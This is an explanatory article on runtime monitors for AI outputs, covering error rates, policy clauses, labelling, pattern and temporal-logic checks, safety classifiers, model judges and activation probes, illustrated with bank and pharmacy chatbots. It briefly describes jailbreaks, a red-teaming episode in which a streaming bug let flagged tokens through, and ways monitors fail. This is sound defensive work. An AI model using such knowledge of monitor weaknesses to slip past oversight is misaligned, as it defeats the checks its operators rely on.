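# Runtime Monitors for AI System Outputs: Design, Validation, Regulation and Market

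## What a runtime monitor is and how its errors are counted

A runtime monitor is a component that checks an AI system's outputs or actions while people are using the system, and that can trigger a response when something breaks a stated rule. It may block an answer, rewrite it, pass it to a human reviewer or record it. The industry calls a monitor joined to an automatic response, such as blocking, a guardrail. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) describes several kinds. Some are lists of banned phrases, some are classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, and some are a second language model instructed to judge the first. All of them let some forbidden text through and stop some text that was fine. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates a monitor needs to know how often each mistake happens, and measuring that is a separate job from building the monitor.

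### One answer, step by step

Suppose a bank forbids its chatbot to give personal investment advice. A customer asks whether to move her savings into a certain fund, and the model drafts a reply saying that moving about half of them would be sensible at her age. The monitor receives this draft before the customer does. Its detector, the part that turns an output into a score or a yes/no verdict, returns 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor flags every output that scores above the bank's threshold of 0.80, so it flags this one. The flag triggers the response, which is to show the customer a fixed message offering an appointment with an adviser instead of the draft. The monitor then logs the draft, the score, the threshold and the response.

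If the detector had returned 0.74, the customer would have read the advice and nobody at the bank would have noticed. The detector ranks a draft scored 0.91 as more suspicious than one scored 0.74, but that doesn't guarantee that 91 in 100 drafts scored 0.91 break the rule. The bank also chooses the threshold. If it had chosen 0.95, the draft scored 0.91 would have gone through.

In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers use prepared questions to assess a model in general, whereas a monitor judges a single output while a real customer waits for it. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that monitoring is still needed after such tests because the tests mostly take place in controlled settings and a model can behave differently when it receives the same input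 twice.

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, which changes the model itself. When this training fails, the model answers the request, and no score or log entry records the failure. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents a checker for the actions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by calling other software) and treats an external check as a complement to such training. The check requires no retraining and can catch mistakes that the trained model still makes. Monitoring the servers is also different from checking outputs, because a chatbot can give forbidden investment advice in 200 milliseconds on servers that are working normally.

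### Where a monitor can sit

The bank could have put its monitor in several places, the earliest being the customer's message. A check there can stop a request before the model starts writing, but it relies on predicting what the model would have written. That prediction can be wrong, because many alarming questions get harmless answers and an innocent question can get a bad one. A check on the finished output examines the actual text. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for protecting AI agents, checks both the input and the output. The output check is the last barrier before the user, so it can still block a bad reply after an attack has influenced the agent. Both checks use the same language-model classifier, which simplifies maintenance, but if the classifier misclassifies a kind of text at the input, it may well do so again at the output.

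Some outputs break a rule only in context. For example, "Yes, about half" is harmless on its own but not as an answer to the question about savings. A monitor can therefore check the question and answer together, but this requires more computation and exposes the detector to whatever the user wrote.

Monitors for agents often have to check actions, and they can do this between the request for an action and its execution. For example, the command `rm -rf /` tells a computer to delete everything on it. Llama Guard is a family of small language models that classify inputs and outputs by type of hazard. *AgentTrust* objects that Llama Guard's verdict on this command would depend on the surrounding text, when the important fact is that the deletion can't be undone. The objection comes from a rival tool, but the difference in what the detectors read is real. Toolkits often monitor several points.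 According to *guardscope* (2026), NeMo Guardrails provides input moderation, output moderation and execution checks. LlamaFirewall combines a detector for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) with a check of the agent against its stated goal and a scan of the code it produces.

Finally, a monitor can read stored logs hours or days after the conversation. In software engineering, verification is on-line when the monitor checks a system as it executes, and off-line when it checks a recorded execution (*Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems*, 2019). A check that holds an output back can prevent the harm, but it has to be quick because every customer waits for it, including the great majority whose answers were fine. A check made afterwards can be slow and can compare thousands of conversations. By then the customer has already received the advice, but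 the bank can still write to them, correct the error and repair the chatbot.

### Older monitors in software, aircraft and online platforms

Engineers were attaching checkers to running programs long before chatbots existed. In model checking, they explore every behaviour of a mathematical model of a system before anyone runs it. Runtime verification, a related field, needs only the run that is actually taking place. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a monitor that follows the run step by step and issues one of three verdicts: true, false or inconclusive. If the rule is that no error ever occurs, a single error makes the verdict false. Until then the verdict usually stays inconclusive, because an error may still occur. The monitor returns true or false only when its observations rule out the alternative. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) explains that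 a monitor works from a formal specification and can take mitigating action when the system departs from it, but uses extra memory and computing time. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, proposes using such monitors on language models, treating the models as opaque components whose outputs must satisfy stated constraints. It is a vision paper and reports no experiments.

Runtime monitors have a second origin in aviation. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce run-time assurance. In this arrangement, a primary controller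 that nobody can fully verify, such as a human pilot or a neural network, flies the aircraft. A monitor watches it, and a backup controller takes over when safety requires it. ASTM's industry standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes the same arrangement, with a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function as its main components.

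Crenshaw (2008) dates an influential form of this idea, a switch between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem, to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two programs for sorting a list, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. The fast program runs inside a verified wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, alter or delete them. The wrapper then checks in a single pass whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the whole system is provably correct whatever the fast program does.

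The proof depends on checking being far easier than sorting. A chatbot monitor has the same structure, with the fixed message about an appointment as its trusted fallback, but it lacks the easy check. Deciding whether a paragraph amounts to investment advice requires interpreting its meaning, and the component that does this is often another language model, about as hard to verify as the first. Hobbs and colleagues warn that even with a verified safety mechanism, run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

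In this respect, chatbot monitors are closer to content moderation, in which online platforms use classifiers and human reviewers to check users' posts against written rules. *AgentTrust* describes Llama Guard and its successors as general-purpose content moderators. A moderation classifier comes without a proof of correctness, so its owner can at most count its errors.

### Four outcomes and six rates

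Every verdict falls into one of four cells. In a hypothetical test, the bank's monitor checks 1,000 answers, and careful reviewers then read every one and decide which actually broke the rule. Their decisions are the ground truth, the labels treated as correct when scoring a monitor.

| | Monitor flags the answer | Monitor lets it through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer breaks the rule | 40 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 50 |
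| Answer is acceptable | 19 (false alarm) | 931 (rightly passed) | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all answers that are violations before any monitoring, 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The flag rate is the share of all answers that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly, 59 of 1,000, or 5.9%. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor catches, 40 of 50, or 80%, and the miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that the monitor wrongly flags, 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 40 of 59, or about 68%.

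People often confuse the last two. About a third of this monitor's flags are wrong even though its false positive rate is 2%, because that rate is a share of all acceptable outputs, which far outnumber the flagged ones. It doesn't mean that 98% of flags are correct. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also misleads. This monitor scores 97.1%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 95%.

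A simple identity ties the rates together:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

With the bank's figures, the share of traffic flagged is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.059. Precision is the correctly flagged share divided by this total, 0.040 / 0.059, or about 0.68. Precision therefore depends on the traffic as well as the detector, and it falls as violations become rarer even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

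In daily use the bank knows only the totals in the bottom row of the table, 59 flags and 941 answers that went through. Reviewers can read the 59 in an afternoon and work out the precision. The 10 misses are among the 941, but reviewers have no reason to open any particular one, so recall, the figure that matters most to someone worried about harm, takes much more work to measure.

Amer and colleagues prove that for some rules, no amount of engineering can bring both kinds of error to zero. They call a guard, meaning a program that checks a finished output, "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output, "permissive" if it passes every permitted one, and "exact" if it does both. For a model that can produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether it breaks the rule. The main step of the proof is that an exact guard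 would itself supply such an algorithm. A ban on a fixed set of phrasings meets this condition. Bans on false statements of arithmetic, or on programs that would do something harmful when run, do not meet it, because no algorithm can decide all such cases. Under such a rule, every guard that blocks all the forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a monitor will make no errors. It is based on a count of strings, most of which no chatbot will ever produce, and as Amer and colleagues stress, it puts no lower limit on the average error in use. Exact enforcement remains possible for outputs of limited length and for some rules about actions, provided that the monitor observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. Amer and colleagues conclude that a requirement defined by meaning or effect should state a tolerated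 error rate and the use and adversary for which that rate holds. By that standard, "80% recall" is incomplete unless the bank also reports whose questions produced the 1,000 answers and whether any of the customers were trying to trick the chatbot.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST set out to learn, among other things, how far organisations can currently make such claims. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of a wider consortium. Alongside the workshops, Rao and colleagues expanded a literature review from 23 papers to 87. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team classified excerpts from the papers in the same way. NIST published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

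The report counts any measurement of a system after deployment as monitoring, including field studies and incident reports, so it covers more than runtime monitors. Rao and colleagues identify six categories but do not sort them by whether they concern outputs, though their definitions and sample quotations make this fairly easy to do.

| Category | NIST's question | Bearing on outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
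| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Direct: wrong or worsening answers |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | None: speed and downtime |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Partial: quality of answers, but also how users behave |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Partial: outputs can reveal an attack or deception |
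| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Partial: some rules govern what a system may produce |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Indirect: effects that appear only across many users |

Rao and colleagues find agreement that monitoring is needed, but also that best practices, validated methodologies and even a common terminology are still nascent. Their evidence comes from notes of unrecorded meetings with practitioners and from literature up to June 2025. It documents what people in the field felt they lacked but does not measure how well any particular monitor performs. Participants did not know what their organisations should do once a monitor had found an anomaly, and one said that the field ignores the measurement of uncertainty in monitoring results. The report also lists a shortage of high-quality ground truth datasets as a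 barrier, citing research on digital health in which labels for deployed systems often arrive late, cost a lot or never come at all. Without those labels, the bank has 59 flags and 941 unread answers but cannot fill in the rest of the table.

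## From a written policy to a monitor that reads text

People can label an answer as a violation only if they know what the rule covers, and most rules start out too vague for that. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about stock, prices and medicines, and its lawyers tell the developers only that it must not give medical advice. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. The chatbot might draft "One or two tablets won't do you any harm", which almost anyone would call medical advice. It might instead draft "The leaflet tells people on warfarin to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen". That is also medical advice of a kind, but the chain would be glad for her to read it, and the developers can't tell from the lawyers' instruction that it should be treated differently from the first draft.

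### Turning the rule into clauses

The developers rewrite the instruction as four clauses, each with a list of similar content that the chatbot may produce.

| Clause | Forbidden | Allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Diagnosis | Naming a condition as the likely cause of a customer's symptoms | Stating what a medicine is for, as its leaflet does |
| 2. Dose | Telling a particular customer how much to take, or whether to start, stop or combine medicines | Quoting a dose or warning from the leaflet |
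| 3. Reassurance | Telling a customer that her symptoms need no clinician | Telling her to see one, or to call an ambulance |
| 4. Crisis | Leaving a customer who mentions suicide or self-harm without a helpline number for more than two further replies | Asking first whether she is safe |

The list of allowed content matters as much as the list of forbidden content, because the forbidden list alone doesn't show a monitor where the forbidden area ends. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic built monitors from a "constitution" that contains both lists. Their example on chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals, and permits listing common medications, explaining household chemicals and explaining high-school chemistry. They found the permitted categories essential for limiting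 wrongful refusals.

Clauses still leave boundary cases, which the developers have to decide. "Most people with a rash like yours just wait for it to clear" doesn't name a condition or give a dose, but a customer could easily take it as a reason not to see a doctor. The developers decide that it breaks Clause 3 and add it to the policy as an example. Exceptions need limits too. If a child has swallowed tablets, the chatbot may tell the parent to call an ambulance, but it may not suggest an antidote.

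Many developers start from an existing list of harms instead. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) adopts the risk categories of a published benchmark to avoid the biases that a new standard might have introduced. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a default policy with 8 broad dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 fine-grained risk types. A general list gives the pharmacy a good start on violence or fraud, but the exception for leaflets depends on the pharmacy's business.

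Separate clauses also make errors easier to find. "That sounds like shingles, so stop using the cream" breaks both Clause 1 and Clause 2, but a detector that catches only the diagnosis still gets the yes/no verdict right. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test set for monitors that receive their policy as text, therefore requires a detector to name every rule an exchange breaks. The pharmacy might otherwise believe its monitor catches bad doses when it catches only the diagnoses that accompany them.

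### Labels, disagreement and error

The chain now asks two pharmacists to label 200 drafts that lie near the boundary. Both call 60 of them violations, and both pass another 100. They disagree about the other 40, with each pharmacist calling 20 of these violations. Their agreement is 80%, but some of it would occur by chance. Each of them calls 40% of the drafts violations, and two people who labelled at random at that rate would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%, of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

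kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

The developers should then read the 40 disputed drafts. If most of them quote a leaflet to a customer who has just described her own illness, the pharmacists are interpreting Clause 2 differently, and the developers can fix the wording, perhaps by allowing a quotation only if the reply adds nothing about her case. If the disputes follow no pattern, better wording will not help much, and a third pharmacist can decide each one.

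The original labels are worth keeping after the third pharmacist has decided, because a settled label doesn't show whether anyone disagreed. For *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) sorted 121 works using a shared manual and settled disagreements by consensus. They explain that they report no reliability statistic because they used the duplicate labels to reach agreement rather than to measure it.

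Plain mistakes in the labels limit how accurately anyone can measure a monitor's performance. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers actually break the policy. The pharmacists wrongly pass 5 of these and wrongly mark 10 acceptable answers as violations, so 98.5% of their labels are correct. A flawless monitor flags exactly the 50 real violations, but only 45 of them are among the 55 answers the pharmacists marked. Its measured recall is therefore 82% (45 of 55) and its measured precision 90% (45 of 50). A real product with a measured recall of 85% would appear to catch more violations than the flawless monitor.

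Label errors can also make a monitor look better than it is. A detector trained on these pharmacists' labels might reproduce all 15 of their mistakes. Its measured recall and precision would then both be 100%, although the true figures are 90% and 82%. The usual remedy is to have an expert reread every case in which the monitor and the label differ. This misses the mistakes they share, so the expert also needs to reread a random sample of the cases in which they agree.

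### Training data from a written list

Two hundred labelled drafts are enough for a first rough test, but training a classifier usually takes far more. Sharma and colleagues generate most of their training examples from the constitution. They start with a "helpful-only" model, which was trained to be useful but not trained to refuse. This model writes questions covering all the categories, then both harmful and harmless answers to each question. A second language model removes any refusals.

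For Clause 2, the pharmacy's generator could write hundreds of questions like the one about warfarin and answer each one twice, once with a personal dose and once with a quotation from the leaflet. The quotation is a hard negative, an acceptable output that closely resembles a violation. If all the acceptable examples were about opening hours, the classifier could do well in training by flagging every mention of a tablet. Once deployed, it would then block the leaflet's warning.

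Sharma and colleagues then translate the examples into other languages, paraphrase them, change the instructions that accompany them and wrap them in known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. The meaning and the label stay the same. The researchers also give a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and ask it to invent new ones, including attacks that extend over several messages. Finally, to limit false alarms, they add ordinary harmless text produced by outside contractors.

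Synthetic labels can be wrong because they come from the instruction that produced each text, not from a person who has read it. If the generator is told to break Clause 2 but cautiously quotes the leaflet instead, the training set contains an allowed answer labelled as a violation. Removing refusals catches one common form of this error, but the pharmacists still need to check a sample of the examples. They also need real customer messages for the test set, because a classifier can learn to recognise the generator's style instead of the rule.

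Sharma and colleagues then train two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The output classifier gives a new score after each token, a word or piece of a word, so it can stop a harmful answer before it is complete. In training, every position in a text carries the label of the whole text, and the classifier minimises

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over all positions of (cross-entropy of label and score)

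Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When the text is harmful, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, helps the model retain its ability to predict ordinary language. A draft that has only reached "For someone of your weight" hasn't broken the rule yet, so the best score the classifier can give is an estimate of how likely the rest is to break it.

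The chatbot can't take back words that the customer has already read, so Sharma and colleagues tried replacing the current score with the highest score so far, and found that this improved performance. With streaming, the safeguard also depends on the surrounding software. During their red-teaming, in which people deliberately tried to make the system fail, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the content. As a result, one participant seemed to have found a general way round the system.

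Their results come from two different sets of classifiers. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of human attacks on a prototype, nobody found a jailbreak that worked across most of the forbidden questions, but the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. The later classifiers, which targeted chemical weapons content, raised the share of jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to over 95% in automated tests. They increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The low refusal figure therefore doesn't apply to the prototype that people tested.

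### Rules about patterns, formats and sequences

The cheapest detector is a fixed rule. For Clause 2, the pharmacy could search each draft for a pattern:

`\b(take|use)\b.{0,40}\b\d+\s?(mg|tablets?)\b`

The pattern matches "take" or "use" followed within about 40 characters by a number and then "mg" or "tablets". The check costs almost nothing to run, takes far less than a millisecond and always gives the same result on the same text. It catches "take 2 tablets now" but misses "two in the morning should do it". It also flags the leaflet's warning, "do not take more than 6 tablets", which the policy allows. A longer list of patterns would fix some of these errors but would never cover every way to phrase a dose.

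A format check works better here because the developers can change what the chatbot has to produce. They could require every statement about a dose to include a quotation and the leaflet's name in separate fields. A program can then confirm that the quoted sentence appears word for word in that leaflet. The check is exact but covers only the quotation, so it wouldn't stop the chatbot from adding "so you'll be fine" in the next sentence.

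Ferrando distinguishes such syntactic checks from semantic ones, which enforce constraints of the domain, including constraints on the order of events. Clause 4 is a constraint on order, because a reply without a helpline number breaks it only after a crisis message. Linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about time, can state this exactly. Let a turn consist of one customer message and one reply. Let c be true at a turn if the message mentions suicide or self-harm, and h if the reply contains the helpline number. G means "at every turn" and X "at the next turn". Clause 4 becomes

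G ( c → ( h ∨ X h ∨ X X h ) )

At every turn, if c is true, the number must be in that reply, the next one or the one after. A limit of k further turns would need k + 1 such alternatives.

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) check formulas like this by progression. After each turn, the monitor rewrites the formula to express what still has to come true.

| Turn | c | h | What still has to hold |
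| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | Clause 4 |
| 2 | yes | no | Clause 4, and the number within the next two replies |
| 3 | no | no | Clause 4, and the number in the next reply |
| 4 | no | no | Nothing can satisfy the rule any more: violation |

If the monitor checks each reply before releasing it, it can stop the reply at turn 4 and have the chatbot add the number. The record also identifies the turn that created the obligation, which a score alone would not.

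Writing the rule formally exposes a flaw in the clause. Suppose the customer closes the window after turn 2. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic for finished conversations in which "at the next turn" is false when no next turn exists, so the formula counts this conversation as a violation. *SpecGuard*'s own rules describe forbidden patterns instead of duties. A pattern of a crisis message followed by three replies in a row without the number would not match this conversation, because it ended after one reply. In both cases, the customer never saw the number. The pharmacy would do better to set k to zero and require the helpline in the first reply.

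To enforce clause 2, a monitor must also remember earlier turns. A customer may describe her liver disease at the start and much later ask "so how many?" The answer "two" would then be a personal dose. Li and colleagues handle such cases with 15 basic facts about a conversation, such as whether the user has stated a harmful aim and whether the reply gives procedural detail. They combine these facts into ten forbidden patterns, four within a turn and six across neighbouring turns. Every pattern requires the reply to contain substantial help, so an alarming question alone can't trigger a flag. Their monitor turns each pattern into a small state machine and releases a reply only if none of them matches.

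Choosing the facts is the hard part. Li and colleagues point out that a fact that already amounts to the final verdict, such as "the reply gives medical advice", makes the logic redundant. A fact about surface wording, such as "the reply contains the word tablet", becomes unreliable as soon as someone rephrases the text. "The customer has described her own condition" and "the reply names an amount" lie between these extremes. Each still needs a detector, usually a language model.

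Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's verdicts are correct if this labelling is perfect, and they also tested it with imperfect labels. They collected logs from AI agents in three simulated environments: a delivery network, a cooking game and a science laboratory. In one setup, a language model labelled the facts at each step and the temporal logic determined the verdict from those labels. In the other, a language model read the whole log and judged it alone. Over 40 runs, small labelling models combined with the logic had higher F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) than the largest models judging alone. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably help them, which suggests that they also had difficulty keeping track of events over time.

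A second experiment used artificial sequences of events, with gaps of 1 to 1,000 steps between the two relevant events. With a simple rule, smaller models began to lose accuracy at a gap of about 10 steps, while the strongest models stayed accurate. With a more complex rule, the strongest models lost accuracy too. The experiments used action logs and artificial events with clear facts, and recognising despair in a customer's message is much harder than recognising that a truck has delivered a package. For a rule spanning three replies, a good judge would probably manage without temporal logic. The logic's advantage should appear in long conversations and with long lists of rules. *LogiDebrief* (2025) divides the work similarly for emergency calls: language models answer narrow questions about the conversation, and temporal logic checks whether the call-taker followed procedure.

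Someone also has to translate the English clause into a formula. *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (Cohen and Peled, 2024) shows that a language model can produce both the formula and a working monitor, partly by checking its own output. But Kekatos and colleagues warn that the guarantee applies to the formula, not the original sentence. If the translation drops a condition, the monitor will enforce the wrong rule without reporting an error. Simple temporal logic also can't express rates, so a limit on the share of false alarms over the past week needs a more expressive language.

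### Trained safety classifiers

A trained classifier doesn't need a list of phrasings or facts. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are language models trained for this task, and anyone can download them. The operator inserts the customer's question and the draft into a template that describes the categories, and the model returns a verdict.

Like any language model, the classifier responds by giving each possible next token a raw number, called a logit. Llama Guard's answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe". ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian answer yes or no to the question whether the text breaks a stated rule. The detector can ignore all the other tokens and compare just two logits, u for the violating answer and s for the safe one:

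score = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

If the warfarin draft produces u = 2.0 and s = 0.5, the score is about 0.82. Calculating it takes one pass through the model, without generating any more text. An operator who reads only the word "unsafe" doesn't have this score and so can't move the threshold.

Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, uses the largest and extracts from its written answer a verdict, a category of harm and, for replies, whether the chatbot refused. The verdict can be safe, unsafe or "controversial", and the operator must decide how to treat controversial text. If the pharmacy counts controversial drafts as violations, the monitor catches more bad advice but also blocks more leaflet quotations. *UniGuard* (2026) had to convert the differing labels of several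 such models into safe and unsafe before comparing them, so the measured error rates depend on that conversion.

A second, streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores each token as the chatbot writes it, much as Anthropic's output classifier does. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), most open models of this type judge only complete responses, which makes it almost impossible to intervene while the chatbot is writing. The streaming version attaches two small classifiers to the language model, one for the user's message and one for the reply in progress.

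A classifier typically fails because its categories don't match the written policy. Llama Guard's developers first trained it on six categories and later on a list of 13 hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) objects that they tested each version under the policy it was trained on, so the results are little guide to its performance under another. The longer list includes specialised advice, such as medical advice, but not the pharmacy's exception for leaflets. The classifier may therefore flag the quotation about warfarin, and that may be correct under its own categories.

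Adjusting the threshold only lets the pharmacy make the classifier stricter or more lenient overall. To change what counts as a violation, the developers must train the model on their own examples or choose one that accepts a policy as input. *SingGuard* and *YuFeng-XGuard* let operators narrow, extend or replace the default categories while the monitor is running. *SingGuard* trains its monitor on different versions of the policy and on counterfactual labels so that its verdicts follow the rules in force rather than a fixed idea of harm.

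### Model judges that read the policy

A model judge is a general language model that receives the complete policy and the text to check, then decides whether the text breaks the policy. Any capable chatbot can do this with a suitable prompt. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models made for this task, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as reasoning models that label text according to a supplied policy and show their reasoning. The operator can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high. OpenAI developed them from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding consistent verdicts on labelling tasks.

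The pharmacy would paste its four clauses into the judge's prompt, along with the allowed content and the boundary cases, then add the conversation and the draft. The judge might write that the draft tells a particular customer that an amount is harmless, that Clause 2 forbids this, and that the exception for leaflets doesn't apply because the draft quotes nothing. It would then return "violation, Clause 2". A pharmacist can check this explanation against the policy, which she can't do with a score of 0.82.

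The explanation may also show that the judge didn't apply the policy. Suppose it flags the leaflet quotation because "combining warfarin and ibuprofen can cause bleeding". This is true, but no clause forbids the chatbot from mentioning a danger. The judge has used its general sense of what is risky instead of the written rule. *ConsisGuard* (2026) counts a rationale as grounded in the policy if it identifies the relevant risk, cites or paraphrases the rule and connects the rule to the input. The rationale about bleeding fails this test because it cites no rule. A model can also reach a verdict in some other way and then write a rationale that passes, so the judge's errors still need to be counted.

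OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these models for nuanced subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for uses where explainable labels matter more than speed. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. The larger model reached 46.3% accuracy on OpenAI's own test of several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. A judge therefore looks most useful to the pharmacy in the first months, before the pharmacists have labelled many examples.

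Long policies are harder to apply because a judge must first find the relevant clauses. In experiments by Alamdari and colleagues, models became less accurate as the number of temporal rules rose from 1 to 20. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* accordingly treats policy length as a choice the operator has to make. *Jev-Guard* (2026) arranges policies in a tree, picks the branch that applies, and then judges the text under that branch alone. It picked the right branch in 93.1% of its developers' test cases. In the rest, it could apply the selected policy correctly and still reach a wrong verdict.

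### Choosing between them

| | Patterns and formats | Temporal rules | Trained classifier | Model judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To change the policy | Edit the pattern | Edit the formula, and add detectors for any new facts | Make new examples and retrain, unless it accepts a policy | Edit the text |
| Time per check | Almost none | Almost none for the logic, plus the time to label each turn | One pass through a model | Several passes, since it writes out its reasoning |
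| Same text, same verdict | Always | As reliable as the labelling | Nearly always | Can vary between runs |
| Typical failure | Misses a paraphrase | A mistaken fact or a bad translation | Applies the categories of its training | Applies general caution in place of the rule |

*Jev-Guard* reports an average of 58 milliseconds for a classification and 240 when the system also had to pick the policy. When used to approve an AI agent's actions, the system spent a total of 1.33 seconds per task on reviews, compared with 4.80 for a language model trained as a judge. No policy violations were observed with either, so the comparison can't show which would catch more of them. *LPG* (2026) also aims to reduce the delay, by compressing some of a judge's written reasoning into internal states, which take less time to produce than text.

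The computing power a monitor needs depends on the size of the model and the length of its reasoning. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed, so the pharmacy could run it on a single machine. According to Maginative, OpenAI said in its launch material that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. Many operators reduce the computing power they need with a cascade, in which a detector that needs little computation screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more, as Anthropic later did in Constitutional Classifiers++.

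A judge's consistency is easy to check, and it is worth doing so before the judge goes into service. The developers can run the judge five times on the pharmacists' 200 drafts and count how many drafts get different verdicts. The share of runs in which the judge flags a draft, such as 0.6 for three out of five, can also serve as a rough score, but it costs five times as much as a single run. The pharmacists will often have disagreed about the same drafts on which the judge is inconsistent, and in those cases the clause probably needs revision more than the judge does.

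The judge's great advantage is that a new rule takes effect at once. Suppose the pharmacy decides that the chatbot may no longer quote children's doses, even from a leaflet. The developers add a sentence to Clause 2, and the judge reads it with the next draft. But some of the pharmacists' labels are now wrong, because the old clause allowed such quotations. The pharmacists have to relabel those drafts and rerun the judge on them before anyone can state its miss rate under the new policy.

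## Reading internal activations and combining cheap and costly checks

A trained classifier or a model judge processes text that the chatbot has already processed. When the pharmacy's customer asks about ibuprofen and warfarin, the chatbot turns her words into numbers and performs billions of calculations on them, and the detector then starts again from the same words. An activation probe is a small classifier that avoids most of this repeated work by taking the chatbot's intermediate numbers as its input, so it adds almost no computation. An operator can then check every exchange while the chatbot is still writing, and use a larger detector only for the few exchanges that look doubtful.

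### What a probe reads

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers, and each layer revises a token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. These revised lists are the model's activations. After a few layers, they reflect the context as well as the word. For example, "two" starts as the same list in "with your warfarin, two should be fine" and "in Leeds we have two shops", but the two lists soon differ. The model uses the last layer's output to choose the next token and does not use most of the other activations again.

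No single number in these lists stands for "medical advice", but a weighted combination of them may track it quite well. A linear probe calculates such a combination for each token:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ to x_d are the token's activations, w₁ to w_d are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The sum inside the brackets is a logit, and the sigmoid function σ turns it into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer produced only three activations per token, and one token's were 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0. With weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −0.5, the sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.0, which gives a score of 0.73. To find the weights, developers run labelled examples through the chatbot, collect the activations and, without changing the chatbot, adjust the probe's weights until violations score high and acceptable text scores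 low.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's second generation of monitors, calculates how much computation a probe needs. A probe that reads every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A small separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

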